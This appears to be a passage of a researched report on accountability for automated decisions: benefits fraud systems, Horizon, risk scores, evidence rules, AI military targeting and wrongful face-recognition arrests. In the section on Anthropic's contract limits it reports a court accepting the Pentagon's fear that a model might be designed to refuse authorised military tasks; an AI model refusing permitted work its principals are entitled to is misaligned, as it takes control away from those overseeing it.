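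An overpayment is not fraud unless the claimant meant to deceive. To establish intent, the agency sent a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had deliberately given false information. Many questionnaires went to old postal addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The claimant then owed the overpayment, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest. A disputed $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 plus interest, and the state collected these debts from wages and tax refunds.

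Failure to reply to a questionnaire was very weak evidence of intent to commit fraud. Suppose 30% of recipients had committed fraud, and that 60% of those who had and 50% of those who had not failed to reply. The likelihood ratio for not replying is then 1.2, which raises the probability of fraud from 30% to 34%. If an agency penalised everyone who did not reply, about two-thirds of the people it penalised would not have committed fraud.

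The state's own review found that the actual results were worse. It examined 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the computer made alone, 85% were wrong. (The often quoted earlier figure of 93% came from the first 22,427 automated findings reviewed.) Staff had some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. Their involvement clearly did not make the findings reliable, but the difference in error rates does not measure how much they helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

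In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants sue agency officials for penalising them without fair notice or a hearing. Michigan's highest court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could claim damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. Three months later, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

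### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in British branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to repay the shortfall.

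A software fault could show a shortfall when no money was missing. If a customer paid in £2,000 and the system recorded the deposit twice, it would calculate that the till should hold £4,000 and report £2,000 missing. Some subpostmasters covered such sums from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not balance, because they could not keep trading otherwise, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting. It employed the investigators and brought most of the prosecutions itself. Some defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge. Courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people, according to Sophie Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*.

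Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in an English court to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act, as SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) recounts, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. According to the Expert Witness Institute, if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it worked.

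A subpostmaster could rarely produce evidence that Horizon was unreliable, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. When she asked for them, prosecutors could object that she had given no reason to doubt Horizon, even though she needed the logs to find one. Prosecutors in England must disclose material that might help the defence, even when a computer is presumed to have been working properly. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed in that duty and had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. It quashed 39 convictions.

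The presumption also encourages a mistake about base rates, because a court could correctly accept that the computer nearly always works and still convict many innocent people. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a serious false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time, yet it produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters steal from 18 branches a year, 12 of the 30 serious shortfalls, or 40%, are false.

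The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended repealing section 69 because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or due to bad data entry. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the Commission's conclusions incorrect, and Horizon's false shortfalls support that criticism, since they looked like ordinary losses. But section 69 was not a reliable protection either. While it was in force in the 1990s, the Post Office also prosecuted people over shortfalls shown by an earlier program, Capture. Campaigners argue that those convictions are unsafe, and the Post Office was still opposing appeals in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026). PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption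 outdated.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on changing the presumption. In September 2026 the government's website still listed it as a closed call for evidence, which suggests that the ministry had not published a response. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates and exclude evidence that a device merely records. That line is hard to draw. Horizon's shortfalls, for example, were calculated from recorded transactions.

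The government also warned that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. That is a fair objection to requiring an expert for every text message, but a much weaker one to handing over existing error logs when a prosecution depends on a computer's calculation. A separate reform, described in the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, would let police use AI to sort and summarise investigation material. If that software overlooked an error log, the defence might never learn it existed.

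### Four points of comparison

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the output measured | Gap between declared income and an average | Mismatch between claimants' and employers' records | Gap between the cash in a branch and the computer's total |
| What the accused had to do | Explain the gap, often with old payslips | Answer a questionnaire within ten days | Show that a system she could not inspect might be faulty |
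| Whether a person looked | Often nobody before the demand for payment | Nobody in 64% of the findings reviewed | Investigators, prosecutors and often a jury |
| How long correction took | Four years to stop; last compensation due in 2028 | Nearly two years to stop; settlement nine years after launch | Ten years from the first press reports to a High Court ruling against the system |

None of the outputs directly measured what the public body claimed. A gap in the figures can be a sign of fraud or theft, but an official has to establish that the gap is real before asking who caused it. In Horizon's case, many people examined the accusations and still assumed the money was missing. Checking whether the loss was real, for example by comparing a disputed deposit with the customer's bank statement, could have exposed the fault.

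It was reasonable for all three bodies to ask about discrepancies, but they were wrong to treat a missing or inadequate explanation as proof. A claimant may have kept payslips that could explain a discrepancy, but a subpostmaster could not see the faults inside Horizon. A body that holds the records, or can get them more easily than the person it is pursuing, should have to produce them before it takes that person's money or liberty.

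Correction was slow partly because each accused person saw only her own case. A subpostmaster who thought she was the only one with unexplained losses might reasonably blame herself or her staff, while the Post Office could see complaints from many branches. Computer Weekly reported seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009, but the High Court did not rule that Horizon contained serious faults until December 2019. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving the faults, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once in 2024. Regular reviews of a random sample of cases could have revealed the pattern earlier in all three systems.

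### Risk scores in sentencing

Unlike a false debt, a forecast that someone will commit a crime cannot be disproved with a document. Wisconsin's highest court considered such a forecast in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

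Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its maker kept the method secret, and that the score described people like him rather than him individually. The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records used to produce the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive written warnings with it. The warnings cover the secrecy of the method, the use of group data, concerns about racial bias, the lack of a Wisconsin validation study at the time, and the need to keep the tool up to date. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

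Checking the inputs protects a defendant only partly. He can correct a wrong age or a conviction that was not his, but he cannot tell whether the program gives too much weight to his age. The CJEU's later ruling on credit scores would entitle a refused customer to learn how her data affected the result. Loomis could not learn that much about his own score before a court sent him to prison. The written warnings may not help much either, since automation bias has persisted despite instructions in some experiments. The ban on letting the score determine a sentence is also hard to enforce, because a judge who has seen the score may not know what he would have decided without it.

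### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In American federal trials, Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. If the expert used software to reach a conclusion, the court can examine the software too. But a party might offer the software's output without an expert, for example through an employee who ran a face search and doesn't know how the system works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*).

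Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated" output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The federal evidence rules committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on the rule, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

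The main argument for the rule is consistency. A party should not be able to avoid questions about a method by presenting its output without an expert witness. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* makes this argument, and the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already do this, especially in criminal cases.

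Many critics objected to the word "machine". Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. Others feared challenges to routine evidence such as location data and security footage. Some said only wealthy litigants could afford the necessary experts, and a few thought there was no problem to solve yet. The cost objection has some force when a defendant wants to use software in his own defence, but without the rule he may have to pay an expert to challenge the prosecution's software.

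The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) responded in May with a narrower draft, which it decided to study further before seeking more comments. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine output and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether those tests resembled the case before them, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access the system. A police force that tested face recognition on sharp photographs would therefore have difficulty defending a match from a blurred one.

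The new wording creates a different problem because judges would have to distinguish AI output from the output of ordinary software. Speakers at expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026 struggled to do this, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An accounting program like Horizon might fall outside that definition, although its output helped convict hundreds of innocent people. A test based on what the output is supposed to prove would cover such a program without requiring judges to decide whether it counts as AI.

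Bellin proposes instead using the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them as proof of what they assert. The committee thinks that rule probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software. That is a good reason not to expect hearsay law to make the output reliable, but it could equally be a reason to exclude the output until someone who understands it testifies.

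Rule 707 had not taken effect by November 2026 and may never do so. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away, and *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they adopt the rule, it would not cover a warrant like the one for Robert Dillon or a risk score like the one in *Loomis*, because the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply to warrant applications or sentencing and do not bind state courts.

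## Choosing military targets with AI

An army cannot undo a mistaken killing the way a benefits office can repay a wrongful debt, and the person targeted rarely gets a chance to respond to the evidence first. The software's role also varies more in war than in a benefits office, and the case for letting it act alone depends heavily on that role.

### Three roles for software

Some military software only proposes targets. It uses intelligence such as phone records and drone video to produce a list of people or buildings, and an officer decides whether to attack. Each entry is a lead, like a name from a face search.

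An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after a person activates it, without anyone approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose pilot chooses every target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

Defensive systems, such as the guns that protect ships from missiles, may have to react faster than a person can. A missile that travels at 700 metres a second and first appears 20 kilometres away arrives in less than 30 seconds. A person can switch the system on and off but may not have time to judge each target. These systems mostly fire at objects in a small area, which reduces the danger to civilians, but they can still kill the wrong people. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British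 jet as a missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the Pentagon told commanders in a September 2026 memo to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. Weighing delay is sensible when a drone is seconds away, but delay is a much weaker reason to skip checks before striking a man asleep at home, unless he is about to attack or disappear.

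### Verification and doubt in the law of war

The main legal rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Even an attack on a fighter is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

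By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the treaty, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2010). The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the ICRC regards the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds every state. In a 2006 case about targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court similarly required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activities of a civilian whom the army accuses of taking part in hostilities.

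States and lawyers disagree about how much doubt over whether a person is a civilian is enough to protect them from attack. If any doubt were enough, armies could lawfully attack almost nobody out of uniform. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that Article 50 applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. In *Prosecutor v. Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. The ICRC's 2009 guidance requires as much certainty as the attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, though not the certainty required in a criminal trial. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status, but in 2023 it revised its manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless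 the available information indicates otherwise.

None of these standards is a percentage. By the earlier formula, an army that attacks whenever it is at least 90% sure treats killing a civilian as nine times as bad as sparing a fighter. But Article 57 is closer to the rule for enquiries, under which an easy check is worth making even when the probability of guilt is already high. An army that is 90% sure of a target but could easily learn more has not done everything feasible to verify it. Less checking is feasible if the target is about to fire a rocket.

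### The reports about Lavender

The best-known account of AI-assisted targeting is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli publications. Its sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, though the number changed with the score the army required. Fortune (2024) repeated the main figures but could not verify them.

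According to these sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people, found that the system was right about 90% of them, and then approved it for wide use. Ynet also reports that the 90% figure came from this check. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people would have been wrongly marked. The sources said that those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

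The estimate of 3,700 is uncertain even if the sources are right. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error alone would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. The estimate also assumes that the checkers could tell who was a militant and that the army kept the same cut-off afterwards. It is not a count of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and strikes on marked people also killed others nearby.

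In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer described human approval as a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male. This check finds a mistake only when the wrongly marked person is a woman, and a reviewer has little chance of noticing anything else in 20 seconds.

The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm before each strike. A military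 spokesman also said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve each target (UPI, 2024).

This disagreement could partly reflect a gap between rules and practice, since directives can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on one. But the two sides also contradict each other about what the software does. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

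### Whether faster targeting protects civilians

People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In August 2021 American forces followed a man's car around Kabul for about eight hours and decided he was carrying a bomb. He was an aid worker, and their strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Software could in principle have found a record of his employer. It can also compare every target with a list of schools and hospitals, and it doesn't get tired or want revenge. The Israeli military told the Washington Post, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but it has not released data that would let anyone check this.

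Whether civilians benefit depends on how an army uses the time it saves. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to gather intelligence on a target and another hour to check it, and software cuts the first hour to a minute. Suppose also that one in ten proposed targets is wrong, and that an hour's check catches 80% of the wrong ones while a 20-second check catches none.

| Method | Targets reviewed in ten hours | Wrong targets approved |
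|---|---|---|
| No software, one-hour check | 5 | 0.1 |
| Software, one-hour check | 10 | 0.2 |
| Software, 20-second check | 450 | 45 |

The army could also keep to five targets and spend almost two hours checking each. This use of the software would be best for civilians. RUSI's analysis suggests that Israel used its tools in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

An army also has trouble measuring its error rate. Someone wrongly penalised by a benefits agency can expose the mistake by producing a payslip, but a man killed because he had a militant's old phone cannot explain why he had it. If soldiers record every man they kill as a fighter, the software will appear to have identified all of them correctly. To estimate the real error rate, an army would have to investigate a random sample of its strikes, using evidence that was not given to the software.

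### American policy on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that the design of an autonomous weapon leave its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. A commander can meet this requirement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually, according to the Congressional Research Service. For example, the commander could limit it to one type of vehicle in one valley for an hour. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems that fire at objects to defend bases and vehicles against fast attacks. It does not ban autonomous weapons or set a maximum error rate, and little of it applies to software that only proposes targets.

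In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to reflect advances in AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. It had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The chapter and the official's account can both be true, since the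 chapter is about the future and the official was describing current practice.

Some safeguards are weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects in an October 2026 report. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports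 that a memo issued on 30 November set deadlines for establishing it.

American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the checks were adequate. If 40 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had almost an hour per target. Glavcom also reports that both sides in Ukraine increasingly rely on autonomous attack systems. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, but that figure includes drones with human pilots.

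### Anthropic's contract limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow every lawful use of its models. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

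PJ Media's opinion piece *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes how two courts reached different results, under different statutes, on designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful because its statute concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under a law that covers anyone able to disrupt or manipulate a system's operation. The majority in the 2–1 decision accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised military tasks. It said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

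The Pentagon's concern is legitimate, because a commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work. But the September ruling did not decide whether Claude can choose targets reliably, and the law applied in the case did not require the court to. A contract is a weak way to protect civilians, since the military can buy from a supplier with fewer conditions. Anthropic's limit on weapons would not, on its face, have prevented the reported use in Iran if a person approved each strike. Congress could require the Pentagon to show how often a system is wrong before using it for targeting, whoever supplies it.

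### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Many states and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, but supporters generally mean that the user must understand how the weapon will behave, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to intervene. This is supposed to set a minimum that no commander can waive, unlike a requirement for "appropriate" judgement, which can be met by a decision made before launch if the military considers that appropriate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that fall below that minimum and any autonomous weapon that targets people. A strict minimum could also prohibit a useful defensive system, so its supporters need to specify how much control is enough when a missile is seconds away.

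States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026, according to the Washington Post's sources, American and Russian delegates had several provisions removed from a draft text. These included requirements that AI systems work predictably and reliably and that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

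At a conference that ended on 21 November, members gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not started negotiations on a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

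In the meantime, existing law applies to these weapons, including the duty to verify targets. But the talks concern weapons that attack without human approval, so a treaty could leave out software like Lavender, whose proposals a person approves in 20 seconds. The deleted verification clause might have covered such software. The expert group could restore the clause, but the United States or Russia could block it again.

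## Who is held responsible when the decision is wrong

A wrongful arrest or penalty usually results from several people's choices, and the person harmed has to find out whose. The table lists these people, along with a duty for each that fits what they control.

| Person | What they control | Duty that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the software works | Test it on realistic cases, publish its error rates and fix faults |
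| Supplier | What customers know about the product | Warn them of its weaknesses and pass on reports of errors |
| Buyer | Whether to use it, for what, and with how many staff | Test it on local cases and pay for enough reviewers |
| Official who sets the threshold | How many alerts there are, and the share that are wrong | Justify the setting and measure its results |
| Reviewer | Whether one particular output goes further | Look at evidence the software did not use |
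| Official who acts | Whether to arrest, penalise or attack | Have enough evidence for that step and disclose what contradicts it |

A reviewer can stop errors only in the cases she has time to check, while a manager's choices affect every case. Suppose the benefits office's software proposes 200 penalties a day, ten of them wrong, and the only reviewer has time to check 36 properly. If a proper check catches 80% of errors, she will typically stop one or two of the ten. Six reviewers could check all 200 and stop about eight. Disciplining her for the errors she misses would not give her more time, and she might protect herself by cancelling penalties at random.

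### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

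In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and that its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

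She bore some of the blame, because she could have watched the road. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning against ending the inquiry with the last person who could have prevented the harm.

### Whether anyone is responsible for a learning system

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A system that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so its maker cannot predict what it will do and its user cannot correct it in time. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

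Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), replies that any gap would result from human choices about who answers for what, not from the technology's complexity. An office may be unable to predict which claimant its software will wrongly accuse, but it can measure how often this happens. If it then uses the software, it has chosen to accept wrongful accusations at roughly that rate. Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon also support Johnson, because their worst errors didn't involve machine learning, yet each institution took years to accept responsibility.

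Her reply works better for duties than for blame. A legislature can make an office compensate everyone its software wrongly penalises, even if the office tested the software carefully and nobody deserves punishment. But it has to give the duty to someone with the power to carry it out. A rule that makes reviewers answer for every penalty they sign would formally assign responsibility, but it would also create a moral crumple zone, in which reviewers take the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

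### Suing the police in the United States

Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. A person arrested because of a false face match faces three main obstacles to such a suit.

Qualified immunity protects an official from paying damages unless the law was already clear enough for her to know that her conduct was illegal. The result can depend on how specifically a judge describes the right that was violated. Courts settled long ago that police may not arrest people without probable cause, but few have ruled on an arrest based on a face match and a line-up. If a judge insists on an earlier case with similar facts, the first people harmed by a new technology can lose because no such case exists yet.

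A warrant gives the officer a further defence. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a judge's approval as strong evidence that the officer had acted reasonably. But the officer is still liable under *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) if a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the application did not establish probable cause. An officer who knowingly or recklessly misled the judge can't rely on the judge's approval either.

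The third obstacle is that, under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is not liable just because it employs the officer. The victim must show that the city's policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count, but only if the city was "deliberately indifferent" to people's rights. To prove that, *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) ordinarily requires a pattern of similar violations by the city's own staff. Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but even if everyone agrees that the victim was innocent, she could still lose against the officer because the law was unclear and against the city because there was no pattern of similar violations.

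### Robert Dillon's claims

Dillon, whom police arrested for a crime committed 300 miles from his home, originally sued three agencies and two officers. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the city of Jacksonville Beach, whose officer obtained the warrant; the Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant ran the search; and the Pinellas County sheriff, who runs the shared search system, FACES.

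The claim against the investigating officer is the strongest. The complaint alleges that he knowingly or recklessly left the number-plate search and his call to Dillon out of the warrant application. If he did, and if a complete application would have failed, as it probably would have, the warrant won't protect him.

The sergeant did not apply for the warrant, but the federal appeals court that covers Florida held in *Williams v. Aguirre* (2020) that an official can be liable for a reckless misstatement that supports a warrant even if someone else applied for it. He can still answer that he passed on the software's figure as a lead and did not know what the officer would do with it. The ACLU's amended complaint, filed in July 2026, alleges that he knew his office's policies did not treat results as positive identifications. It also alleges that the office had no written policy requiring a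 warning on results sent to other forces. Both could be true, but the second allegation puts more of the blame on the office than the first does.

The claim against the city relies on its brief policy, its lack of training and the fact that no supervisor reviewed the application. The city also promoted the officer to corporal less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges. The promotion cannot have caused the arrest, but it may be evidence of what the city tolerates. *Connick* is a harder problem for the claim, because other police forces, such as Detroit's, made most of the wrongful arrests that the complaint lists before Dillon's. His lawyers therefore argue that the danger of building a line-up around a face match was obvious. The Supreme Court has left open the possibility of liability without a pattern of similar violations when the need for training is that obvious, but it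 has described the exception as narrow.

Jacksonville's sheriff had an earlier warning in the case of Willie Lynch, in which the analyst testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. However, one disputed case is weak evidence of a pattern, and a Florida appeals court upheld Lynch's conviction. The sheriff's office also described Jalil Richardson as an "85% match", but it arrested him in 2026, after Dillon's arrest, so no one could have learned from his case in time.

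The amended complaint drops the Pinellas sheriff. The original complaint alleged that he gave at least 196 agencies access to more than 38 million images without setting a minimum picture quality, requiring warnings or tracking what happened after a search. When asked in 2016 whether his office audited searches for misuse, he said, "No, not really." The operator of a shared system can see every agency's searches, so it is well placed to notice repeated errors. It could refuse blurred pictures, or withdraw access from agencies that do not report wrongful arrests.

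The ACLU does not explain the change, but the amended complaint also drops the claim that the sergeant used FACES and refers only to "an FRT database". Dillon's lawyers may have learned that another program produced the match, or become unsure which one did. Either way, no remaining defendant is accused of running the search system, and the company that wrote the software was never a defendant.

No court appears to have ruled on these claims. The ACLU of Florida's case page, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), listed the status as "Filed" in the summer. The evidence that cleared Dillon was easy to get. Prosecutors exonerated him after he sent them text messages showing that he had worked normally that day, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

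### Rulings and defences in similar suits

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky gave plaintiffs like Dillon some help by refusing to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The detective argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw "good reason" to think that a full account of how the detective had identified Osorio would have prevented the warrant.

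The ruling does not bind courts in Florida, and at this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The detective denies wrongdoing and can raise immunity again once there is evidence. Osorio's case is also easier than Dillon's in one respect, because he claims the detective relied on the match alone. Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after a match and a line-up, lost her suit without a trial, according to the title of the court's *Opinion granting Defs MSJ* (motion for summary judgment). A witness's identification makes it easier for an officer to claim she reasonably believed she had probable cause, even when the software's error helped produce that identification.

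Angela Lipps's suit against Fargo, North Dakota, shows how responsibility can become unclear when more than one police force is involved. She spent almost six months in jail and lost her home and car after a false face recognition match prompted her arrest. Police in neighbouring West Fargo held the licence for the software, made by Clearview AI, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Fargo stresses in its defence that other agencies ran the searches. The city admits that it had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training. It pleads qualified immunity, says its detective also used other methods, and argues that any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties it doesn't control, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

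The detective who asked for the warrant should not be excused because the search was run elsewhere, since he decided what to do with the result. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, Lipps also alleges that West Fargo police saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If she can prove this, it is good evidence of what a reasonable officer would have done. Her claim against the city is harder. The federal appeals court for North Dakota held in *Szabla v. City of Brooklyn Park* (2007) that a city cannot be deliberately indifferent to a right that was not yet clearly established, so both claims could fail if the court defines her right narrowly.

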